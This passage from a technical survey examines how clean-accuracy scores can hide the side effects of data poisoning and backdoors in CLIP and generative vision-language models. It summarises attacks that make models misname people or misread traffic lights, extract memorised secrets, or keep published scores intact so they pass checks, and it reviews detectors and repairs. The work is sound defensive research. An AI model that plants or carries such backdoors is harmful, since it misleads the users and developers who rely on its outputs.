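Here $\bar s_{cj}$ is the average similarity between images of class c and the description of class j. Over more than 200 templates on eight datasets, low margins in the worst classes correlated with low accuracy in those classes. Comparing the poisoned model's margin with its control's can reveal a shift before many predicted labels change. If the closest rival of "sheep" changes from "goat" to "aeroplane", that is suspicious even when recall hasn't changed.

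### Accidental triggers

Clean test images carry no trigger by definition, but ordinary pictures can contain something like it. A backdoor with a striped patch might respond to a striped shirt, and one with text like a watermark to a stock photograph. ImageNet may have too few of these to affect the average. The evaluator has to collect a set U of natural pictures that resemble the trigger, none of them from the attacker's class t, and compare the models on it:

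$$G=\frac{1}{|U|}\Big(\#\{\text{poisoned model answers } t\}-\#\{\text{control answers } t\}\Big)$$

If the poisoned model gives the attacker's label to none of 300 such pictures, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If it gives that label to 20 of them and the control gives it to one, that would be a bad result, because people would trigger the backdoor without any attacker present.

Web data may contain backdoors that nobody planted. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions for images whose embeddings lie unusually far from the rest. They found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, that appear 798 times and make up roughly 0.03% of the dataset. They then searched for a pattern that makes a model match any picture with that caption. When they pasted the pattern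 onto ImageNet test images, it worked 92.4% of the time on their own model. A pattern recovered the same way from a published OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M, worked 98.9% of the time.

I would be careful with these success rates. An optimised pattern can make many clean models give a chosen answer, so the rates mean little unless they are compared with those of patterns recovered for ordinary captions. They also don't measure how often a real photograph of a cake misleads the model. Still, a control model trained on Conceptual Captions learned from the same 798 pictures, so it is "clean" only in the sense that the experimenter added no poison.

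Some attacks use an ordinary object as the trigger. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion (2025)*, the attacker leaves the images unaltered and gives the false label to those that already contain a chosen concept. The paper counts a test image as clean only if it lacks that concept, which can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose the concept appears in 2% of ordinary photographs and the control gets 60% of those right (invented numbers). If the poisoned model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by 1.2 points, but this loss doesn't appear if the test excludes the ones with the concept.

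### What studies of poisoned CLIP models report

Few studies of poisoned CLIP models publish any of these checks. Bansal and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Carlini and Terzis all report averages as their main clean scores. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), on detecting poisoned pairs, also evaluates models by accuracy on the whole clean test set, as do Liang and colleagues in their follow-up, *BadCLIP++* (2026).

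Researchers could compute recall and false-label counts for the target class from existing data. Singh and colleagues note that "banana" is the usual target in this literature, so the results would be comparable across papers. Attack success rates can't replace these figures, because those rates cover only images with the trigger.

Huang and colleagues trained 20 poisoned models and reported one clean accuracy for each. Nine of the ten with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored between 15.2% and 15.7%, but the tenth scored 6.4%, and its backdoor worked only 13.2% of the time. That looks like a failed training run. Per-class scores would have helped show whether accuracy fell across all classes or collapsed in only some of them.

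Yang and colleagues came closest to measuring the damage class by class. They ran their attack on every combination of the 20 classes in Flickr-PASCAL and reported how high the attacker's pictures ranked for each combination. "Person" was the hardest class to use as the attacker's target, probably because people also appear in many pictures with other labels. These rankings measure only the attack's success. Recall for all 20 classes in the same models would have shown which neighbouring classes the attack harmed. Jian and Yang's study of preference poisoning did measure clean accuracy, but only on held-out images of a single class in each task.

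### Which losses matter

Many users could reasonably ignore the loss of one rare class. The unpoisoned model that Shao and colleagues tested failed completely on ten ImageNet classes, and people still find such models useful. Someone who searches holiday photographs may never notice that the model has stopped recognising one species of fish, so average accuracy is close to the right measure for them.

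ImageNet's average gives every class a weight of 0.1%, and a user's own images may have quite different proportions. If $w_c$ is the share of class c among them, the loss this user sees is

$$L_{\text{use}}=\sum_c w_c\big(\text{recall}_c^{\text{control}}-\text{recall}_c^{\text{poisoned}}\big)$$

A 20-point fall in recall for sheep lowers overall accuracy by 0.02 points if sheep make up one in 1,000 pictures, as each class does in ImageNet, but by 10 points for a farm where half the pictures show sheep. Some errors also do more harm than others. A false "banana" in a photo album is harmless, but false labels for a banned product would matter a great deal to a shop that removes listings automatically.

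The comparison with CLIP's natural failures is also limited, because those failures occur where the data or class names happen to be poor, whereas an attacker picks the concept, presumably one that matters to somebody. For targeted poisoning, it also helps to report the loss on the chosen concept separately from the loss on everything else.

Before training, the evaluator should name the classes that matter and the largest accuracy loss acceptable for each. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of a class's images, showing that the class lost less than five points takes at least 217 images, even when both models have the same accuracy on that class (calculated). ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, which is too few.

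## Results for models that generate text

A generative vision-language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which outputs count as correct. Changing this rule can affect a model's score more than the poisoning does.

### Scoring free text

Question-answering sets come closest to the accuracy tests for CLIP. GQA asks about ordinary photographs, for example what colour an object is, and accepts one answer per question. VizWiz consists of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them, with answers from ten other people for each question. Jian and Yang tested their preference-tuned models on both sets and asked for a single word or short phrase. They marked a GQA answer as right only if it matched the accepted answer exactly, apart from capital letters and small differences in punctuation. VizWiz gives partial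 credit. In its simplest form, the score of an answer a is

$$\text{score}(a)=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\text{number of people who answered } a}{3}\Big)$$

so an answer that only one of the ten people gave earns a third of full marks.

Exact matching makes the score sensitive to style. If the accepted answer is "red", a model that writes "The bus is red" gets no credit. Tuning on long descriptions could teach a model to answer in sentences, which would lower its GQA score even if it understood the pictures as well as before. Reading a few dozen of the answers that became wrong after tuning will usually show whether this happened.

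Caption scores compare the model's description of a picture with descriptions that people wrote. CIDEr, a common one, counts the runs of n words that the texts share:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\cos\big(v_n(\text{caption}),\,v_n(\text{reference}_r)\big)$$

Here $v_n$ lists how often each run of n words occurs in a text, weighted toward runs that are rare across the dataset, and R is the number of human descriptions. The final score averages this value over n from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a constant.

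Scores based on shared words can miss the kind of error that targeted poisoning causes. If the human description is "a man rides a red bus", the incorrect caption "a man rides a blue bus" shares five of its six words with the description, while the correct caption "somebody travelling on a crimson coach" shares only one. A steady caption score therefore shows that the model still writes normal captions, but is weaker evidence that they are true.

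Another language model can judge longer answers. Jian and Yang gave GPT-6-luna the question, the attacker's answer and the tested model's response, and asked it whether the response applied the attacker's answer to the main person or object. They did not give it the images, so the ground truth came from how the images had been sorted. They also compared its judgments of the poisoned Qwen3-VL-2B models' responses with those of a keyword rule and with their own reading.

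| Clean pictures of | Correct according to the judge model | According to the keyword rule | According to human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 86.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Blue cars | 97.8% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Green traffic lights | 97.2% | 95.5% | 96.0% |

The judge model gave higher scores than the human readers on all three tests, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. That gap hardly matters for an attack that succeeds on 98% of pictures, but it is larger than many of the side effects in this literature. The error would cancel if the judge overrated the control model by the same amount, but this comparison covers only poisoned models, so it can't show whether that happens. People could check by rating a mixed sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each answer.

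### Why validation loss is weak evidence

Developers often watch the validation loss, which is the training loss on examples they held back from training. For a model that writes text, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, write the loss on a reference text s with T tokens (words or parts of words) as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})$$

where x is the input and $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token t. The loss measures how probable the model finds each token of the reference text when it already has the correct text up to that point. It never uses an answer that the model wrote itself.

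In an invented example, answers have 20 tokens, one of which is a colour. Poisoning cuts the probability of the right colour from 0.9 to 0.1 for traffic lights, which appear in one validation example in 100. The average loss per token rises by only 0.001, although the model gets nearly every traffic light wrong. If the probability of the right colour instead falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in every example, the loss rises by 0.02, nearly twenty times as much, but a model that always picks the most probable word gives the same answers as before.

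Poisoning can change a model's loss very locally, as in Al Mamun and colleagues' attack. Their poison makes a model memorise a secret that appears elsewhere in its training data, such as an identity number on a form, by keeping the loss high on numbers that differ from the secret in a few digits. Using poisoned data alone, the attack extracted up to 83% of secrets from vision-language models and, according to the paper, preserved the models' overall quality. An ordinary validation set is unlikely to contain any of those similar numbers, so a developer could learn almost nothing about the attack from its average loss.

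Preference tuning adds another difficulty. Jian and Yang used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{P(y^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{P(y^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one, P is the probability under the model being trained, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If tuning makes the better answer half as likely and the worse one a twentieth as likely, the loss drops to 0.58 (calculated). The DPO loss can therefore fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely.

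### Poisoned instruction tuning

*Shadowcast*, by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), is the earlier of the two studies with published clean scores. The team tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pictures with detailed descriptions and up to 200 poisoned ones. In one task, the poisoned pictures showed Joe Biden, and their descriptions correctly named him. Pixel changes too faint to notice made the vision encoder represent these pictures like pictures of Donald Trump. The tuned model then called Trump "Biden" in ordinary photographs.

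The other three tasks made the model confuse two dashboard warning lights, describe junk food as healthy, and describe video games as good for physical health. With 50 poisoned examples, the attack on Trump's name succeeded more than 95% of the time and the attack on warning lights more than 80%.

Xu and colleagues also tuned a control model on only the clean images. The ranges below cover all four tasks at six poison rates from 0.28% to 5.71%.

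| Test | Clean control | Poisoned models | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 56.28% | 55.15% to 56.66% | 1.13 points |
| GQA | 59.72% | 59.20% to 60.13% | 0.52 points |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the poisoned models perform at the same level as the clean one. The GQA results support this fairly well. The largest VizWiz loss would fail an equivalence test with a one-point margin, but it is the worst of 24 results, so it would look bad even if the differences were due to chance alone.

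The scores at a poison rate of 0.57% are more informative than the extremes because they show whether the four tasks agree. On VizWiz, the four poisoned models scored from 0.05 points below the control to 0.13 points above it. On GQA, all four scored 0.24 to 0.36 points below it. The paper gives error margins of 0.16 to 0.29 points for these GQA scores, and all four models are compared with the same control, so a loss of about a quarter of a point is plausible but far from certain.

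Few questions in GQA or VizWiz are likely to concern Donald Trump or an engine warning light, so neither score is a good measure of performance on the attacked concepts. Xu and colleagues had people rate answers about pictures of those concepts from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the picture. The ratings mostly held steady, apart from a small drop in relevance for junk food. They show that the false answers read well, but they don't measure the attack's side effect on clean accuracy.

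In the video-game task, a model tuned only on clean data already described playing video games as good for physical health on about half the test pictures. An attack success rate therefore needs a clean control too, or the evaluator will attribute to the attack responses that the model would have given without poisoning.

### Poisoned preference tuning

Jian and Yang poisoned a later stage of training in much more recent models. These were Qwen3-VL, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5, another open model family, with 1 and 8 billion. Their clean preference set contained 5,172 pairs of picture descriptions and 7,111 pairs of answers about whether an object appears in a picture.

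In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was correct. For traffic lights, each pair had a picture of a green light, with "green" as the preferred answer and "red" as the rejected one. The poisoning changed only the picture's pixel values, by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After tuning on such pairs, Qwen3-VL-2B called red lights green in 98.0% of test pictures. In the other two tasks, the poisoning made the models call Trump "Biden" and red cars blue.

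The table gives the traffic-light results for Qwen3-VL-2B, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give the standard deviations between runs, in points.

| Poison rate | VizWiz | GQA | Spread on VizWiz | Spread on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% | 57.6% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 37.8% | 56.9% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3% | 37.9% | 57.0% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4% | 37.6% | 57.2% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 37.6% | 57.3% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

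Jian and Yang describe these results as showing no substantial degradation. The largest drop is 0.7 points, on GQA at the lowest poison rate, or nearly 90 fewer correct answers on about 12,600 questions. If the small spreads are taken at face value, the 90% interval for this drop runs from 0.65 to 0.75 points (calculated). That is entirely outside a half-point margin, so on a strict reading the poisoned model failed the equivalence test.

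The spreads are suspiciously small, though. One GQA question is worth 0.008 points, so the three clean runs differed by about one answer out of 12,600. Scores from three separately tuned models should differ more than that, although they can match by luck. Jian and Yang don't explain what changed from run to run, so the 0.7-point difference may still be within normal variation.

The loss also shrinks from 0.7 points at a 2% poison rate to 0.3 points at 5%, which is evidence against simple damage from the poison. More poison also means more training on pairs with correct answers, which could offset some harm. But if the control scored slightly high by chance, that would explain the small losses at all four rates just as well.

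It would help to know which GQA answers changed. Many GQA questions ask about colours, and a model that has learned to call red lights green may also call other red things green. If most of the newly wrong answers were about colour, the poison would be the most likely cause. If they were spread evenly over all kinds of questions, the cause would more likely be the tuning or chance.

In one of the larger Qwen model's three tasks, GQA accuracy rose from 60.8% without poison to 61.1% or 61.2% at every poison rate, and VizWiz accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the control's 46.1%. The smaller model's loss therefore doesn't seem to be a general effect of the attack.

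### Clean accuracy on only one class

Jian and Yang also report a "clean accuracy" that covers only some of the clean inputs. For traffic lights, it is the share of green lights that the model identifies as green. Red lights without a trigger are also clean inputs, but the paper uses them only to measure attack success. The paper states this definition explicitly, but a reader who sees 97.2% labeled "clean accuracy" could easily assume that it covers all clean inputs.

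A model that answered "green" to every traffic light would have 100% clean accuracy by this definition and 100% attack success. The poisoned model came close, with 97.2% clean accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the control, and wrong answers on at least 98% of red lights.

When the attack works on clean pictures, every success is also an error. If $w_a$ is the share of test pictures from the attacked class, accuracy over both classes can be no higher than

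$$A\ \le\ w_a\,(1-\text{attack success rate})+(1-w_a)\,A_{\text{other class}}$$

with equality only if the model makes no errors on the attacked class besides the one the attacker wants. The table applies this formula to Qwen3-VL-2B with equal weights for the two classes. The last column is calculated, and in each column the control comes first.

| Task | Reported clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy over both classes, at most |
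|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Trump, 2% poison | 88.5% → 86.0% | 0.0% → 79.8% | 94.3% → 53.1% |
| Blue and red cars, 5% poison | 90.0% → 97.8% | 0.5% → 66.5% | 94.8% → 65.7% |
| Green and red lights, 2% poison | 90.2% → 97.2% | 1.0% → 98.0% | 94.6% → 49.6% |

On traffic lights, the reported figure rises by 7 points while the highest possible accuracy over both classes falls by 45. The true fall may be smaller, because the control model could have made other errors on red lights, such as calling them yellow. Even if the control model had recognised only 80% of red lights, accuracy over both classes would have fallen by at least 35 points.

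The attacker intended most of this loss, but someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know about it. Judging by its GQA score of 56.9% and clean accuracy of 97.2%, they would think the model works normally, but it can't tell a red light from a green one.

Part of the rise to 97.2% may come from the extra training pairs, all of which showed green lights with the correct answer. Jian and Yang's control with random pixel changes reached 92.0%, and an unsuccessful attack by another method, with the same 2% of added pairs, reached 94.5%. The three attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time scored higher, at 97.2% to 98.0%. This fits a general lean towards answering "green", which would raise accuracy on green lights and lower it on red ones. However, the test has only 200 green lights, and a conservative standard error for the difference between two such scores is about two percentage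 points.

The other tasks don't show this pattern. On cars, the control with random pixel changes did about as well as the poisoned model. On pictures of Biden, the poisoned model scored 2.5 points (five pictures out of 200) below the model tuned on the clean set, and the control scored 2.3 points below the clean-tuned model. The poison is therefore very unlikely to be the main cause of the poisoned model's drop.

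The inequality doesn't apply to backdoors, because the pictures that count towards attack success carry the trigger. It can still be unclear which inputs count as "clean". *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, covers triggers in the image, in the text and in both at once. If a backdoor needs both parts, the model should answer normally when an input contains only one, but testing only inputs with neither part can't show whether it does.

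### Comparing with the model before tuning

Another experiment by Jian and Yang shows how much the choice of control matters. They tuned the three other models on the poisoned pictures they had made for Qwen3-VL-2B. They also tuned each model on the same selected pairs with the original pictures. All the scores below are for the class not under attack.

| Model | Task | Before tuning | Tuned, original pictures | Tuned, poisoned pictures |
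|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Biden | 68.0% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Blue cars | 91.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Green lights | 90.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Biden | 0.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Blue cars | 63.0% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Green lights | 20.0% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Biden | 15.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Blue cars | 91.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
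| InternVL3.5-1B | Green lights | 86.5% | 90.5% | 92.5% |

All nine poisoned models scored higher than they had before tuning, by an average of 17.5 points. Compared with the models tuned on the original pictures, five scored higher and four scored lower, with an average difference of 0.2 points (calculated). The clearest example of this contrast is InternVL3.5-8B on blue cars, where the poisoned model scored 27 points higher than before tuning but 3 points lower than the model tuned on the original pictures.

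The individual differences are too small to interpret. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a single run on 200 pictures, so a 3-point difference would be only six pictures. The poison was also weaker on these models, with attack success between 12.5% and 59.0%. On average, though, changing the pixels seems to have had little effect on the class that the attacker left alone.

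The low scores on Biden have a separate cause. According to Jian and Yang, the InternVL3.5 models tended to refuse to identify people, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Tuning on pairs that name a person made the 1-billion-parameter model much more willing to identify people, whether or not the pairs were poisoned, and its score tripled. A developer who added the refusals on purpose is unlikely to consider this an improvement. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers avoids the problem.

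Jian and Yang also tried the junk-food task from Xu and colleagues. Three models had clean accuracy between 95.5% and 99.0%, but the table has no control, so it's unclear whether poisoning affected these scores.

### How the results compare with those for CLIP

The two groups of studies introduce the poison at different stages, so the rates are hard to compare. The table includes only studies with a clean control.

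| Study | What the attacker changed | Stage | Poison rate | Vision encoder | Change in clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, CLIP | Captions | Training from scratch | 0.01% to 0.084% | Trained | −2.0 to +1.2 points |
| Yang and colleagues, CLIP | Pairing of images and captions | Further training | 0.08% to 0.52% | Trained | −2.6 to +3.0 points (Hit@10) |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | Pixels, with true descriptions | Instruction tuning | 0.28% to 5.71% | Frozen | −1.1 to +0.4 points (VizWiz and GQA) |
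| Jian and Yang, Qwen3-VL-2B on traffic lights | Pixels, with correct preferences | Preference tuning | 2% to 5% | Not stated | −0.7 to 0.0 points (VizWiz and GQA) |

The generative models have the highest poison rates and the smallest changes in clean accuracy. The rates look less extreme as numbers of examples. At a 2% poison rate, Jian and Yang added about 246 pairs, and Xu and colleagues needed only 50 examples for a strong attack. Carlini and Terzis used 300 examples to backdoor CLIP, but their training set was far larger.

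The amount of training also differs greatly. Xu and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 128, or about 28 steps, while Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP models for 64 epochs on 3 million pairs. A model that changes little during tuning has less opportunity to get worse, poisoned or not. Jian and Yang extended one experiment to five epochs with 8% poison and report that clean accuracy stayed high, but again only for the class not under attack.

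A frozen vision encoder limits what the poison can damage. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 joins a large CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna. Xu and colleagues froze this encoder and trained LoRA weights, small matrices added to the language model. Every clean picture therefore has the same embedding in the poisoned model and the control. A linear probe on the encoder would give the same score for both, even though the poisoned model identifies Trump as Biden. Any side effect must come from how the rest of the model uses the embedding, so only a test of the written answers can detect it.

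Contrastive training changes both encoders, so there is good reason to expect larger side effects from poisoning it, but the published scores can't confirm this. One-point changes on GQA and ImageNet aren't comparable because the benchmarks measure different abilities, and none of these studies compared the effects of poisoning with the same encoder trained and frozen. That experiment would take little compute with LLaVA-1.5. It needs one tuning run for each combination of clean or poisoned data and frozen or trained encoder, four in all, repeated over several seeds and scored on the same questions.

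## Using clean accuracy to check a downloaded or repaired model

Most people who use a vision-language model didn't train it and can't train another on clean data for comparison. They download a checkpoint, run a standard test and compare the result with the score the publisher reported. A match is good evidence that the file is intact and the test code works, but very weak evidence that nobody poisoned the model.

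### When the score matches

If the training data was already poisoned, the publisher measured the model's accuracy with the poison's effects included. Anyone who repeats the test on the same file should get the same score, whatever the poison did to accuracy. For example, Huang and colleagues found a birthday-cake backdoor in a released OpenCLIP model, and the model's published accuracy already includes any effect of the cake pictures.

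A mismatch is more likely if someone trains a released model further on poisoned data and uploads the result. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) includes community fine-tuned checkpoints in its threat model. The attacker can run the ImageNet test before uploading, discard any model that does badly, and publish the score of the one they keep. Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing a finished model's weights. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), one classifier edited this way lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy, while others lost 0.3 points or less.

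Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is poisoned once its score has matched:

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\pi\,P(\text{match}\mid\text{poisoned})}{\pi\,P(\text{match}\mid\text{poisoned})+(1-\pi)\,P(\text{match}\mid\text{clean})}$$

Here π is the probability before the test. Suppose that 1% of checkpoints are poisoned and that a checkpoint matches if it scores within one point of its published score. Suppose also that differences in software and test settings make clean checkpoints vary around their published scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. About 95% of clean checkpoints then match. The table is calculated from these invented rates.

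| Side effect of the poison | Poisoned checkpoints that match | Probability of poison after a match | Probability of poison after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 points | 91% | 0.96% | 1.9% |
| 1 point | 50% | 0.53% | 10% |
| 2 points | 2% | 0.02% | 18% |

If an attack lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points, a match reduces the probability of poison only from 1% to 0.96%, which hardly justifies running the test. A match is convincing evidence only against attacks that lower clean accuracy by about two points or more, and an attacker who checks clean accuracy wouldn't release a model with such a large drop.

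A clean control would reveal smaller losses, but the downloader usually lacks the training data and computing power to produce one. Comparing the checkpoint with other people's clean models is a poor substitute. *When the World Lies* (2026) tried a similar comparison on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. On its diagnostics, three of four poisoned checkpoints fell within the normal variation among clean ones.

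Backdoor detectors look for signs other than clean accuracy. For each class, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a change to the input image that pushes the model towards that class, then uses the results to decide whether the model has a backdoor. It is meant for attacks on CLIP's learned prompts that leave both encoders intact, which a linear probe on the image encoder would miss. Someone who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples instead. Huang and colleagues estimate that their detector can clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

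### When the score is too low

Suppose a downloaded model scores five points below its published accuracy. There are several innocent explanations, and most take less time to check than poisoning:

1. Compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the publisher's. A different checksum means a different file, perhaps another version of the model or a copy that somebody trained further.
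2. Run the same test code on another checkpoint with a well-established score. If that one also scores low, the fault is probably in the test.
3. Check the prompts, class names, image size and cropping. Changing only the class names moved SigLIP 2's ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points in the tests by Volkov and colleagues.
4. Check whether the software loads the weights at reduced numerical precision.
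5. Find out whether anyone fine-tuned or repaired the model. Clean fine-tuning alone cost OpenAI's CLIP 4.3 points in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

If the drop remains after these checks, something probably went wrong in training or someone changed the weights. Possible causes include availability poisoning and an ordinary failed run. Average accuracy can't distinguish between them, but per-class scores may help. A loss confined to a few related classes, or one label predicted too often, is more suspicious than a uniform decline. It is sensible to use another copy until someone finds the cause.

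### Separating the repair from the poison

A repaired model has been through at least two changes, and its clean score reflects both:

$$A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{repaired}}=(A_{\text{control}}-A_{\text{poisoned}})+(A_{\text{poisoned}}-A_{\text{repaired}})$$

The first bracket on the right is the drop in clean accuracy caused by the poison, and the second is the drop caused by the repair. If the repair restores lost accuracy, the second bracket is negative.

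CleanCLIP, the repair method of Bansal and colleagues, trains a poisoned model on clean pairs with two losses. The ordinary contrastive loss keeps images aligned with their captions. A self-supervised loss pulls each image and each caption towards an altered copy of itself, without using the pairing between images and captions. The self-supervised loss weakens the association between trigger and caption, but used alone it also weakens the associations the model needs. The table shows the results for the model they trained from scratch with a simple patch as the trigger.

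| Repair | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Cost of repair | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | | 99.94% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 18.49% | 0.57 points | 99.8% |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 13.05% | 6.01 points | 0.9% |
| Both losses, 10,000 pairs | 18.71% | 0.35 points | 53.0% |
| Both losses, 100,000 pairs | 18.10% | 0.96 points | 10.46% |
| Both losses, 100,000 pairs from COCO | 15.03% | 4.03 points | 29.31% |
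| Both losses, 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions | 15.14% | 3.92 points | 2.5% |

The two repairs that reduced clean accuracy the least also left the most of the backdoor in place. A claim that a repair preserved clean accuracy therefore means little without the attack success rate. The full method's 0.96-point drop in accuracy was the largest among the four triggers tested, and the drops for the other three were between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

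Bansal and colleagues attribute the larger drops in clean accuracy with COCO and SBU Captions to differences between those captions and the original training data. But they also raised the learning rate to 0.0005, fifty times the value in the main experiment, and gave the self-supervised loss eight times the weight. These changes could explain much of the drop in accuracy.

Another repair trained the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. The reported clean accuracy rose from 19.06% to 40.86%, but most of this apparent gain comes from a change of test. The first score is zero-shot, while the second comes from a model that has learned from ImageNet's labels. A linear probe on the unrepaired model had already reached about 40%.

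### The cost on stronger models

When Bansal and colleagues repaired their poisoned copy of OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. They describe the total fall of 2.6 points from the original checkpoint as slight.

Singh and colleagues found larger losses of clean accuracy on the same architecture. Their method, *Perturb and Recover*, repairs CLIP by pushing its embeddings away from those of the poisoned model. On the model with the noise patch, it lowered clean accuracy from 57.5% to 53.3% and attack success from 99.2% to 6.3%. CleanCLIP lowered the same two figures to 53.0% and 14.5%.

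The clean scores are similar partly because Singh and colleagues set the strength of their method to match CleanCLIP's clean accuracy on one poisoned model, then used that setting on others. This makes the attack success rates easier to compare, but the similar clean accuracy is not independent evidence in the method's favour.

They also applied their method to OpenAI's model without poisoning it first, a control that most repair studies lack. ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, and the COCO retrieval score fell from 72.8% to 70.0%. The 5.3-point drop on ImageNet was larger than the 4.2-point drop from repairing the poisoned model. On COCO, both models fell by 2.8 points. Nearly all of this loss must come from the repair itself.

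The seven models with ordinary triggers ended between 52.9% and 54.4%, on average 0.9 points below the repaired clean model (calculated). That gap could be a lasting effect of the poison, but the poisoned models had also trained for five extra epochs. Repeated repairs of the same model had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so chance may also explain part of the gap.

Other encoders lost more accuracy. The repair lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7.7 and 8.5 points on the two poisoned ViT-L/14 models, while CleanCLIP lowered it by 4.8 on each. On SigLIP, *Perturb and Recover* lowered ImageNet accuracy by about five points but COCO retrieval by 10.6 and 12.4, so someone who checked only ImageNet would miss most of the damage. Singh and colleagues chose the strength for SigLIP without a search, and a better setting might reduce these losses.

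Clean accuracy after repair also depends on the amount of clean data used. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the repaired ResNet-50 with the striped patch scored 48.4% instead of 53.0%. Singh and colleagues also tested a repair with 50 poisoned images among the 250,000 pairs. Clean accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 53.5% when all the repair data were clean. A 2.7-point loss would be surprisingly large for so few images, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone attributes the loss to the poison.

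### Training that resists poison

RoCLIP and Semantic Shield are designed to keep a model from learning the attack during training. The loss in clean accuracy from either defense is the difference between a model trained normally and one trained with the defense on the same data.

RoCLIP regularly replaces each image's caption with the most similar one from a pool of random captions, and also trains on altered copies of the images and texts. In the main comparison by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, RoCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 3.0 points but improved linear-probe results. They also separated the two parts of the method in a smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs, which helps explain the better probe results.

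| Training | Probe on CIFAR-10 | Probe on CIFAR-100 | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 62.1% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Altered copies only | 72.9% | 48.4% | 0.33% |
| Caption pool only | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0.67% |
| RoCLIP, with both | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% |

RoCLIP's probe scores are 5.0 and 2.2 points higher than plain CLIP's, but 5.8 and 8.8 points lower than those of CLIP with altered copies. The altered copies raise the scores, and the caption pool removes more than half of that gain. Comparing RoCLIP only with plain CLIP doesn't reveal this loss. However, the pool cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 12.5% to zero.

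Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP to OpenAI's ResNet-50, training the released checkpoint on the data with the noise patch. The resulting model scored 47.4%, about 10 points below the model they gave ordinary training on the same data. RoCLIP ran for 24 epochs and ordinary training for five, so the longer training accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, used a language model to list visual features that fit each caption, such as paws or grass. Their training discourages the image encoder from attending to regions that match none of these features. They tested a clean control, undefended poisoned models and defended models on the same retrieval tests. Across 20 comparisons (five attacks, two datasets and both search directions), the poison lowered Recall@10 by an average of 0.1 points and the defence lowered it by another 1.0 (calculated).

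Individual results vary widely. One faint-noise backdoor lowered the score for finding COCO captions by 3.2 points, while a warping backdoor raised the same score on Flickr30k by 1.5 points. Much of this variation is probably chance, because the poison rate was only 0.01%, or about 15 image-caption pairs for Flickr30k. The tables don't include the spread between runs.

The table below compares the two kinds of change, using the same model design and test set within each row. For OpenAI's checkpoint, the change with poison includes the effect of the further training that introduced the poison.

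| Model and test | No poison | Poisoned | Repaired or defended | Change with poison | Change with repair or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch, ImageNet | Not reported | 19.06% | 18.10% | Unknown | −0.96 points |
| Bansal and colleagues, OpenAI's ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.6% | 58.4% | 57% | −1.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Singh and colleagues, OpenAI's ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59.6% | 57.5% | 53.3% | −2.1 points | −4.2 points |
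| The same models, finding COCO captions (Hit@5) | 72.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% | +0.5 points | −2.8 points |
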